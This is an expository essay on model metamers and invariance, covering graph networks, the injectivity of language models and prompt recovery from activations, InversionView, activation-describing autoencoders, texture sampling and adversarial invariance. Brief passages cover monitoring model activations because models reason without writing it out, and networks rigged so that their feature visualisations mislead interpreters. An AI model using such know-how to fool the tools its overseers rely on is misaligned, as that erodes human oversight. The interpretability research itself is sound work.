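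### Results on five graphs

Xu and colleagues tested six types of graph network on five datasets. In Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, linked nodes tend to have the same label, while in Squirrel and Chameleon they often do not. Only PubMed has continuous features. In the main experiment, the researchers kept the edges fixed and matched the first layer's activations.

They combined two measurements into a consistency score. *S* is the cosine similarity between the metamer's features and the target's, which for on-off features is the share they have in common if equally many are on. *M* is the share of nodes that the network labels the same way in both graphs. The score is

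*C* = *SM* + (1 − *S*)(1 − *M*).

For a graph convolutional network (GCN) on Cora, *S* is 0.114 and *M* is 0.964, so *C* is 0.114 × 0.964 + 0.886 × 0.036, or about 0.14. The table compares this network with Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, which had the highest scores. All values in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | GCN: *S* | GCN: *M* | GCN: *C* | Graphormer: *S* | Graphormer: *M* | Graphormer: *C* |
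|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 11.4 | 96.4 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 94.6 | 18.6 |
| CiteSeer | 8.0 | 96.1 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 93.2 | 18.9 |
| PubMed | 22.2 | 99.9 | 22.3 | 42.7 | 99.8 | 42.8 |
| Squirrel | 5.0 | 84.3 | 19.2 | 46.3 | 82.8 | 47.6 |
| Chameleon | 7.5 | 88.8 | 17.0 | 19.7 | 86.1 | 28.1 |

Metamers from the first layer of an image network usually look like their targets, but here the features have changed almost completely. Narrow layers are a likely reason. Xu and colleagues tried widths of 16, 32 and 64 units, far fewer than Cora's 1,433 features, so by the Jacobian count the features can change in most directions without affecting even the first layer's output.

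Three changes raised the consistency score across all the networks and datasets: adversarial training, skip connections, and replacing ReLU with ELU, which does not set all negative values to zero. Adversarial training gave the steadiest improvement. Wider layers also raised the score, and matching a deeper layer lowered it.

However, the score can also rise because the search works badly. With the edges fixed, an exact match at the first layer forces every later activation to match, so *M* would be 1 and *C* would equal *S*. The GCN's metamers for Squirrel change 15.7 per cent of the labels, so they are not exact matches. These failures contribute 0.149 of the score of about 0.19, and the score would drop to 0.05 if all the labels agreed. A change that makes a network harder to match can therefore appear to reduce excessive invariance. PubMed is the safest dataset for comparisons because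 nearly all its labels agree.

When Xu and colleagues searched over edges, the new graphs scored nearly 100 per cent for structural similarity, but only about 80 per cent of the labels agreed. They concluded that metamers of this kind do not exist for the two networks they tested. A failed search cannot prove this, and there are simple counterexamples. Six nodes with identical features can be joined in one ring of six or in two triangles. Either way, every node has two identical neighbours, so a network that only combines each node's features with those of its neighbours cannot distinguish the two graphs.

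The similarity measure also rates the ring and the triangles as identical, because it compares how often each pattern of neighbours occurs in the two graphs. It ignores which node has which neighbours, so the score can be near 100 per cent even when the search has changed many edges.

### Should people set the standard for graphs?

Feather and colleagues compared networks with people because they were testing models of human sight and hearing. People don't perceive a list of 1,433 on-off features the way they perceive images or sounds. Xu and colleagues did not test people and instead used cosine similarity as a stand-in for human intuition.

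Word overlap is a doubtful standard even for documents. Two papers on the same subject may share only a tenth of their words, and a good classifier should still give them the same label. Such a pair would get a consistency score of 0.1, which counts as a failure. Comparing the scores with those of pairs of real papers on the same subject would show how much of the low similarity is a fault.

A better standard is whether the network preserves the information its task requires. If a change to a molecule's graph alters whether the molecule is toxic, a network that predicts toxicity should represent the two graphs differently, whether or not a person would notice the change. Xu and colleagues' last experiment comes closer to testing this. They retrained each network on PubMed metamers and tested it on the original graph. Accuracy ranged from 71 to 78 per cent, compared with 76 to 78 per cent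 after training on the original features, so the metamers had kept much of what the task requires. The unchanged edges probably contributed to this accuracy. Training one network, GraphSAGE, on the metamers of another, GAT, lowered its accuracy from 76.7 to 74.7 per cent, although the paper describes these metamers as completely impairing GraphSAGE.

### Why different prompts almost never match exactly

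A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, in which the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. Only the activations at the last position depend on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from them.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last position. If a model is injective, meaning that no two inputs give the same output, every matching set contains only the target.

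A model with one weight shows why. Suppose it receives two whole numbers from 0 to 10 and outputs *x*₁ + *wx*₂. If *w* is 2, the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) match because both give an output of 2. But each pair of different inputs matches for at most one value of *w*, and there are finitely many pairs, so only finitely many values of *w* allow any match. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them. For example, no two different inputs match if *w* is √2.

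The proof for transformers follows the same plan.

1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
2. Find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If they differ at an early token, for example, an attention head can copy that token's information to the last position. The function is therefore not zero everywhere.
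3. Combine all pairs of prompts. Their number is finite, so the weights that allow any match still have no volume, and random starting weights avoid them with probability one.
4. Show that training preserves this. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot concentrate a continuous distribution of weights on a set with no volume.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length, starting weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The model's functions must also be analytic, which excludes ReLU because of its corner. Two tokens with identical input vectors would break the result, but under random initialisation this has probability zero. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result from the last layer to every layer. Its assumptions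 also exclude common practices such as clipping gradients and training in low precision.

Injectivity here depends on the inputs being actual prompts. If the inputs to the one-weight model could be any real numbers, each output would again have a whole line of matches, whatever the weight. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise notes that language models are invertible when the inputs are restricted to text, but that an arbitrary input generated to reproduce a model's outputs need not resemble the original. A continuous search over the vectors that represent tokens can therefore still find metamers, but they may not correspond to any text. The restriction to discrete inputs also matters in Chubb and Yellott's theorem about dipole histograms.

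### Reconstructing a prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the result into an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c and the prompt is "a b". The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on a, b and c in turn until the activations match, and finds a. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" in the same way and finds b at the second position. For a prompt of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, SIPIT needs at most *T* × *V* trials. It still recovers the prompt if the errors in the activations are less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates.

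The tests of SIPIT used GPT-2 Small and 100 prompts of 20 tokens, including ten random sequences. SIPIT used gradients to decide which tokens to try first and recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered them all but took 3,890 seconds. An existing gradient-based method for finding prompts recovered none of them in more than 6,000 seconds.

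The theorem implies that it is possible in principle to recover a prompt from the last position alone. SIPIT's success does not show that this is practical, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

### Near matches remain

Even when no two inputs give exactly the same output, some pairs can come very close. With *w* = √2, the one-weight model gives 7 for (7, 0) and about 7.07 for (0, 5). If the inputs can go up to 100, the outputs for (99, 0) and (0, 70) differ by about 0.005. The closest pair is likely to be closer when there are more possible inputs, and a language model has an enormous number of possible prompts.

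Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distances were 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among 343 billion pairs.

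According to von Strauss, the distances grow with depth because the activations get larger, and they stay roughly constant after correcting for this. The increase therefore does not mean that deeper layers separate prompts better. The measurements also suggest that near matches are a bigger problem for long prompts, because the smallest change in the activations per altered token shrinks as prompts get longer.

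Rounding can turn a near match into an exact one. Von Strauss shows that rounding every activation to a multiple of *δ* cannot create a match if *δ* is less than *m*/√*d*, where *m* is the smallest distance between the activations of two different inputs and *d* is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations and a smallest distance of 0.001, this guarantee requires *δ* to be below about 0.000016. In practice, von Strauss found no exact matches when storing activations with 8 bits, but a few with 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. These results are compatible because rounding the weights changes the function a model computes but does not round the activations it produces.

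Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds, so some long prompts must share exactly the same stored activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at the last position, and at 16 bits each, they can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ combinations of values. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more 3,900-token prompts than that, and the model accepts much longer ones. Most of these prompts are gibberish, however, and nobody has a practical way to find a matching pair.

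### Reading an activation from its near matches

If almost every prompt has its own activations, an exact match reveals nothing about which differences the model treats as important. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, therefore look at all inputs whose activations are close enough to the target's:

{ *x* : *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(target)) ≤ *ε* }.

Here *f*(*x*) is the activation vector being studied, *D* is a distance measure and *ε* is the tolerance. In two of the case studies, *D* is the relative error used in the image searches, with *ε* = 0.1.

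The set is too large to list, so Huang and colleagues train a second, small transformer to reconstruct inputs from activations. They add randomness to vary its outputs, then run each output through the original model and measure how far its activation is from the target. This measurement identifies bad matches, which could go undetected with the image generators described earlier. The second transformer can still miss part of the set, which would make an activation seem to contain more information than it does. Huang and colleagues check for this by listing the inputs in one of the case studies and by constructing inputs that would contradict their interpretation.

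One case study uses a two-layer transformer trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8", the model has to count the letter after the bar and predict the 8. It was right for 99.53 per cent of test inputs. The table shows what Huang and colleagues found at three places in the model for an input in which the letter to count is g and the answer is 3.

| Where they read the activation | What the near matches share | What varies |
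|---|---|---|
| At the g after the bar, before the first layer's MLP | The letter g | The count, which is 3 or 4 |
| At the same g, after the MLP | The letter g and the count 3 | The other letters and their order |
| At the colon, in the second layer | The count 3 | The letter being counted |

Before the MLP, a block that processes each position separately, one input with four g's was closer to the target than another with three. After it, only inputs with three g's were within the tolerance, so the MLP had made the count more prominent. The second layer then copied the count, but mostly not the letter, to the colon, where the model makes its prediction. Huang and colleagues confirmed this route by replacing activations with those from an input with a different count. Replacing them at either of the two steps accounted for the whole change in the prediction.

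Another model, trained to add three-digit numbers, shows why the closest matches can mislead. For the target "982+347", the activations at the plus sign after the first layer were closest to those for inputs starting with 98, which suggests that these activations encode the first two digits. But they differed by at most 0.0184 between any two inputs, so every input is a near match at a tolerance of 0.1. When Huang and colleagues replaced the activations with their average, the model's answers hardly changed. The activations can therefore differ between inputs, as the injectivity theorem requires, without the model using the difference.

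The same model usually represented the tens digits of the two numbers separately. When those digits added up to 9, the one case in which a carry from the ones column reaches the hundreds, it represented only their sum. Huang and colleagues also found that the model didn't reliably pass on this carry, which explained all its errors in the first digit of the answer.

InversionView has limits. A person still has to spot what the samples share, and its distance measure treats all activations as equally important. The largest model in the study, GPT-2 XL, has only 1.5 billion parameters. Because the samples also resemble the training inputs, the method is unlikely to find the bizarre matches that image searches produce.

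### Translating activations into text

A newer approach describes an activation in words instead of listing inputs that produce it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, so the typical error is 45 to 63 per cent of an activation's distance from the average.

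Descriptions can reveal things that are hard to spot in a list of similar inputs. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But descriptions can contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text. InversionView's samples are easier to check, because running the model on each one shows whether its activation is a near match. A description is also weaker evidence about invariance, since a detail it omits may still be in the activation.

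Both approaches are meant to reveal what a model represents without relying on what it writes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques for monitoring a model's activations directly.

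## What a match shows about a representation, and what it does not

Real matches are approximate, so a match shows only that the two inputs' representations at that stage differ by no more than the remaining error. Claims about what the model uses, how closely it resembles people or how it treats ordinary photographs need further evidence.

### What the stage keeps and what the model uses

A model does not necessarily rely on everything a metamer and its target have in common, because a stage can carry information that nothing after it uses. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes an extreme case, an image classifier that keeps all the information in its input until the last step. Before that step, its only exact metamer of a photograph is the photograph itself. Yet the classifier needs very little of this information. Using only the 200 or so directions in which its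 final features varied most, simple classifiers could sort photographs into 100 classes about as well as with all the features.

To find out which information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its output changes, as in the experiments on the letter-counting transformer.

Metamers also don't show what single units respond to. Suppose one unit responds to fur and another to grass, and a photograph produces the activations (3, 1). A second network replaces the two units with (fur + grass)/√2 and (fur − grass)/√2, so the same photograph produces about (2.83, 1.41). This change preserves all lengths and distances, so the loss is the same for every image. A search that starts from the same noise takes the same steps in both networks and ends at the same metamer, although no unit in the second network responds to fur alone.

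### What follows from failing or passing

If people cannot recognise a metamer that closely matches the original at some stage of a model, that stage has lost information they need to name the object. The model up to that stage therefore cannot fully explain how people recognise objects, though it may still be part of the explanation. Feather and colleagues give the example of sound statistics averaged over time. These do not preserve speech, but there is considerable evidence that people use them when they listen to sound textures. The brain could compute the averages and also keep the details that speech requires.

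Passing a metamer test shows much less than failing one. A model that copies its input passes, because its metamers are identical to their targets, but it does not explain how people recognise things. Researchers therefore still need ordinary tests of whether a model can do the task.

People can also recognise a metamer for two reasons. It may look just like the target, as most metamers from early stages do, or it may look different but still clearly show the same kind of object. The second case is better evidence for the model, because the model has discarded differences that people can see but ignore when they name the object. To tell the cases apart, Feather and colleagues suggest combining the recognition test with the classical indistinguishability test.

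### How a close match can hide a lost feature

A match can look excellent by relative error even when a feature has disappeared completely. Suppose the target's activations are (100, 1) and the candidate's are (100, 0), so the second feature is gone. The difference has length 1 and the target's activations have length √10,001, or about 100, so the relative error is only about 1 per cent, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 decibels.

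A later stage may depend on that feature. If the next unit computes 0.01 times the first activation plus 10 times the second, it outputs 11 for the target and 1 for the candidate, so an error of 1 per cent grows to 91 per cent.

Whether two inputs count as a match also depends on the scale of the activations. The last row of the table assumes that, across many images, the first activation has a mean of 100 and the second has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

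| Scale | Target | Candidate | Relative error | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (100, 1) | (100, 0) | 1% | 40 dB |
| Second activation multiplied by 100 | (100, 100) | (100, 0) | 71% | 3 dB |
| Both activations standardised | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 200% | −6 dB |

The first two rows can describe networks that give identical outputs for every input. If an engineer multiplies a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divides its outgoing weights by 100, the two changes cancel. An exact match stays exact after this rescaling, but the relative error of an approximate match can change from negligible to very large.

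The right scale for measuring the error depends on the purpose. Standardising prevents a few large activations from dominating the error, but it can exaggerate differences in units that have no effect on later layers. Measuring the error at later stages as well shows whether the network amplifies it. Checking that the network gives both inputs the same label is a weaker test, because the label can stay the same while the scores that determine it change a lot.

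Ono and colleagues used different scales for searching and scoring. Their search compared raw predicted brain responses and reached typical relative errors of about 1 per cent, but for the transfer scores they standardised the prediction for each voxel. The average score within a family, −0.087, corresponds to an error of about 29 per cent of the typical distance between unrelated photographs. The difference in scale explains only part of this gap, because most of these scores come from models fitted to other people, which the search had not tried to match.

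Comparing a metamer's distance from its target with the distances between natural images can also expose a poor match. Tausani and colleagues used Feather and colleagues' code to generate metamers of 120 photographs, then measured how far the metamers' activations were from those of the photographs. At a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50, the distance was 3 per cent of the average distance between two photographs of the same category, compared with 93 per cent for the standard ResNet50. At this layer, only the adversarially trained network's metamers fit Tausani and colleagues' description of the metamers as far closer to their targets than natural images are to each other.

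They may have measured the distance at a different point in the network from the one the search matched. But without an explanation, these images are weak evidence about the standard network's invariances. This problem does not affect the 2023 study, because Feather and colleagues checked its matches separately.

### Drawing a fair sample of the matching set

A search from noise finds some members of the matching set, and the starting image and the optimiser influence which ones. In *Exploring Texture Ensembles by Efficient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2000), Zhu, Liu and Wu defined a texture as the set of all images with the same statistics, and tried to sample from that set with equal probability for every image.

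Images with the right statistics are too rare to find by generating images at random and keeping those that fit. Zhu and colleagues instead used a Markov chain, a sequence of random changes in which each depends only on the current image.

1. Start with an image such as white noise, and pick a pixel at random.
2. For every grey level the pixel could have, compute *G*, the total mismatch between the image's statistics and the target's.
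3. Draw the pixel's new grey level at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−*G*/*T*), where *T* is called the temperature.
4. Repeat this across the image, lowering *T* after each sweep, and record images whose statistics match within a set tolerance.

Suppose a pixel can be black, with a mismatch of 0, or white, with a mismatch of 2. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 reduces the chance of sampling white from 27 per cent to 2 per cent. If both colours match equally well, each has a 50 per cent chance at any temperature, whereas gradient descent would leave the pixel at its starting value.

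Zhu and colleagues used histograms of the responses of 56 filters as the statistics, and matched most of their textures to within 1 per cent after 20 to 100 sweeps. The chain then took a long time to reach a clearly different image. They sped it up by changing a whole patch at a time, in the shape of one of the filters. On a large image of cheetah skin, this brought the average error below 1 per cent within 100 sweeps, while changing single pixels left a large mismatch.

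Poor sampling can mislead researchers about which statistics matter. Heeger and Bergen's method, which matched histograms of filter responses, failed on some textures, and other researchers concluded that a texture model also needs the relations between filters. Zhu and colleagues questioned that conclusion because the method neither guarantees a close match nor samples fairly from the images that match. Their own histogram-matching method reproduced many textures, though not patterns larger than its biggest filter. They also used different filters from Heeger and Bergen, so better sampling may not be the only reason for their success.

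Zhu and colleagues also stress that a fair sample contains typical images, not the most probable ones. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads. Similarly, a search with a smoothness penalty looks for the smoothest image that matches, which can be just as unrepresentative.

For a deep network, a fair sample would probably still look like noise. Almost all possible images are noise, so if the matching set contains many noise patterns, they could vastly outnumber its photographs. A fair sample can show what most of the set looks like but may miss the few images that matter most in practice.

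### Looking for extreme members

Researchers can instead look for the matching inputs that differ most from the target in ways people care about. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* does this by running an invertible classifier in reverse. The researchers took the class scores from one photograph and the rest of the output, which is not used to choose the class, from another. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first.

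This is excessive invariance, meaning that the scores stay the same although the object in the image has changed. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG19, mislabelling 29.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs compared with VGG19's 28.7 per cent. An ordinary gradient search on ResNet152 produced the same kind of failure.

The ignored remainder still contained information about the class. When the researchers trained a second classifier on the remainder alone, it predicted the class better than the scores did. They attribute this to the usual training loss, which trains the scores to predict the label but does not require them to use all the available information. They therefore trained the second classifier to predict the label from the remainder while training the main network to prevent this. Afterwards, swapping the remainders of two handwritten digits changed the style of a digit but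 not which digit it was.

Extreme members show how far an invariance can extend, but not how common such cases are. Using them can also reverse the result of a comparison. Tausani and colleagues made one metamer and one "stretched" image from each of the 120 photographs at each of three levels. They found the stretched images by searching for inputs that preserve one class unit's response but change the activations at a chosen level as much as possible. Six standard networks then classified all the images into 12 categories. The table gives their average accuracy.

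| Network that produced the images | Type of image | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | Metamer | 99.9% | 93.9% | 31.0% |
| Standard ResNet50 | Stretched | 39.7% | 47.6% | 77.9% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | Metamer | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | Stretched | 84.3% | 72.2% | 72.1% |

Other networks recognise 99.4 per cent of the metamers even at the late layer, which suggests that adversarial training has removed nearly all the strange invariances, but the stretched images suggest that many remain. The two results are compatible because a stretched image has to match only one unit's response, and only loosely. The image generator probably also makes the standard network's late-layer images easier to recognise.

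Repeating a search many times does not guarantee a broad sample either. For a unit that responds to chickadees, Tausani and colleagues made 500 stretched images at each level and estimated that the images varied in only 10 to 30 independent ways. Their generator takes 4,096 numbers, and holding one unit's response fixed should remove only one degree of freedom. The estimate therefore reflects the images this search tends to find, and perhaps the limits of estimating from 500 points, more than the size of the unit's matching set.

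### Do unnatural inputs matter?

Nobody trains an image classifier to handle patterns that look like television static, so its response to them may be weak evidence of how it works on photographs. Ono and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they have not tested whether their findings hold for more natural metamers.

The objection matters more for some claims than for others. If a network is supposed to explain human vision, its predictions for strange images count too. People see those images with the same visual system they use for photographs, and they see noise where the model's activations indicate a dog. Colour scientists relied on unusual stimuli, such as mixtures of three narrow bands of the spectrum, to find out what the eye discards. But if an engineer only wants to know how often a classifier will mislabel holiday photographs, a metamer that no camera will record is poor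 evidence.

An invariance that is harmless on familiar inputs can cause errors after a small change. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* shows this with handwritten digits. In the training images, the position of one extra pixel at the left edge revealed the label. A ResNet made no errors on these images, but when the researchers removed the pixel, it mislabelled 73.8 per cent of the digits, though all were still legible. It had learned to ignore the digit. A metamer with the same pixel and a different digit would have revealed this fault, which ordinary test images containing the pixel would not.

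After ordinary training, the invertible network mislabelled 57.1 per cent of the digits without the pixel, and it still mislabelled 34.7 per cent after the modified training.

Strange inputs also arise when software changes a signal until a model responds in a desired way. Feather and colleagues expect model invariances that people lack to hinder uses such as model-based speech enhancement, because the software could make changes that produce the desired response in the model but sound wrong to a listener.

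### Can synthetic images mislead about natural ones?

Feature visualisation, in which researchers search for an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, raises a related worry. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations were unrelated to their normal behaviour. They added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 per cent accuracy, and used it as a switch. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. Rewiring the whole last layer of an image classifier in this way lowered its accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

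Ordinary networks have no such switch, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered one. They compared its activations for a visualisation of a class with those for photographs of that class, on a similarity scale where two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, so the activations for a visualisation of a cat were about as unlike those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for a photograph of an aeroplane were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

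Metamers are less vulnerable to this criticism because a match is a fact about the network, however strange the image. If a stage gives nearly the same activations for a noise pattern and a picture of a dog, that remains true whatever we later learn about photographs. But Feather and colleagues note that a metamer's activations generally differ from the target's at stages before the matched one. The invariance may therefore depend on combinations of early responses that photographs rarely produce.

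Researchers could apply Geirhos and colleagues' check to metamers by comparing the metamers' early activations with those of the targets, using the same two reference points. A low score would be a reason not to draw conclusions about natural images from the metamers alone. The check is necessary but not sufficient, so such conclusions could still be wrong after a high score.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images produce a unit's highest and lowest responses is not enough to predict its response to other images, unless one already knows a lot about the function the unit computes. Matches have a similar limit, because a match for one photograph of a dog is not enough to predict which changes a nonlinear network will ignore in another photograph.

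### People may have private invariances too

If people also have idiosyncratic invariances, a network's failure may be normal for any system that recognises objects, and the network may model a person at least as well as another person does.

If people also have invariances of their own, they would still fail to recognise images that the network treats as equivalent to a photograph, but this failure would count less against the network. The improvements from adversarial training and low-pass filters do not show that evolution or experience has removed such invariances from people.

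### Recognition without discarding information

The recognition test is easiest to interpret if people recognise an object by discarding all information irrelevant to its identity, but they might instead keep that information in a separate part of the representation. The *i-RevNet* classifier shows that a network can recognise objects well while keeping this information until the very end.

Each block of the network divides its input into two halves, *a* and *b*, and outputs

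*a′* = *b* and *b′* = *a* + *F*(*b*).

*F* can be any function, including one that discards information. For example, if *F* squares its input, the halves (*a*, *b*) = (3, 2) become (2, 3 + 4), or (2, 7). To go back, the network reads *b* = 2 from the first half and computes *a* = 7 − 4 = 3. Squaring alone would lose the sign of *b*, but the block keeps a copy of *b*.

| Network | Can recover its input from the final features | Parameters | ImageNet error |
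|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 26 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, wide version | Yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, compact version | Yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

The compact version recovered ImageNet photographs from its final features with a relative error of about 0.000003. A network can therefore classify well without discarding information in its earlier layers, though this one still discards most of it at the end, when it averages the features over positions and computes 1,000 class scores.

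An invertible network can still have many near-metamers. For a typical photograph, Jacobsen and colleagues found that 1,000 of the compact version's 150,528 directions accounted for 80 per cent of its squared sensitivity, and 10,000 accounted for 97 per cent. A small change along a direction outside the top 10,000 therefore moves the activations, on average, only about a sixtieth as far as the same change along one of the top 1,000. A search that stops at an error of 1 per cent could return an image that looks quite different from the target. Whether such a difference is lost in practice depends on how much noise there is in whatever reads the activations.

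A network can keep information separate without making human-like decisions. The classifier in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* is also invertible up to its scores, but researchers could change the object in a photograph completely without affecting those scores. If people recognise objects by separating variables, a good model also needs a final step that uses the same variables they do.

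### What a metamer study should report

The following details would let a reader judge what a study's metamers show:

- The exact stage, including whether it comes before or after a ReLU, whether all branches have rejoined, and whether the search matched every activation or only averages.
- The loss, optimiser, number of steps, starting inputs and any prior, with some results obtained without the prior.
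- The remaining error on the original scale and after standardising each unit, compared with the distances between unrelated inputs and between inputs of the same category.
- The error at later stages and in the final output, as well as whether the label stayed the same.
- The number of failed searches and the rule for excluding them, separately for each model and stage.
- How much the metamers of one target vary across different starting inputs, and whether a search for extreme members found worse failures.
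- The exact question people answered, the number of options, the chance level, and their accuracy on the unaltered targets.
- Whether people compared the metamers with the original or only with each other.
- How similar the metamer's activations are to the target's at stages before the matched one, if the study draws conclusions about natural inputs.
- How other models respond to the metamers, including copies of the same network trained from different random weights.
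- An experiment that changes the activations directly, if the study claims that the model uses a particular feature.
- The behaviour the model is supposed to explain, and the result that would count against it, both chosen before the experiment.
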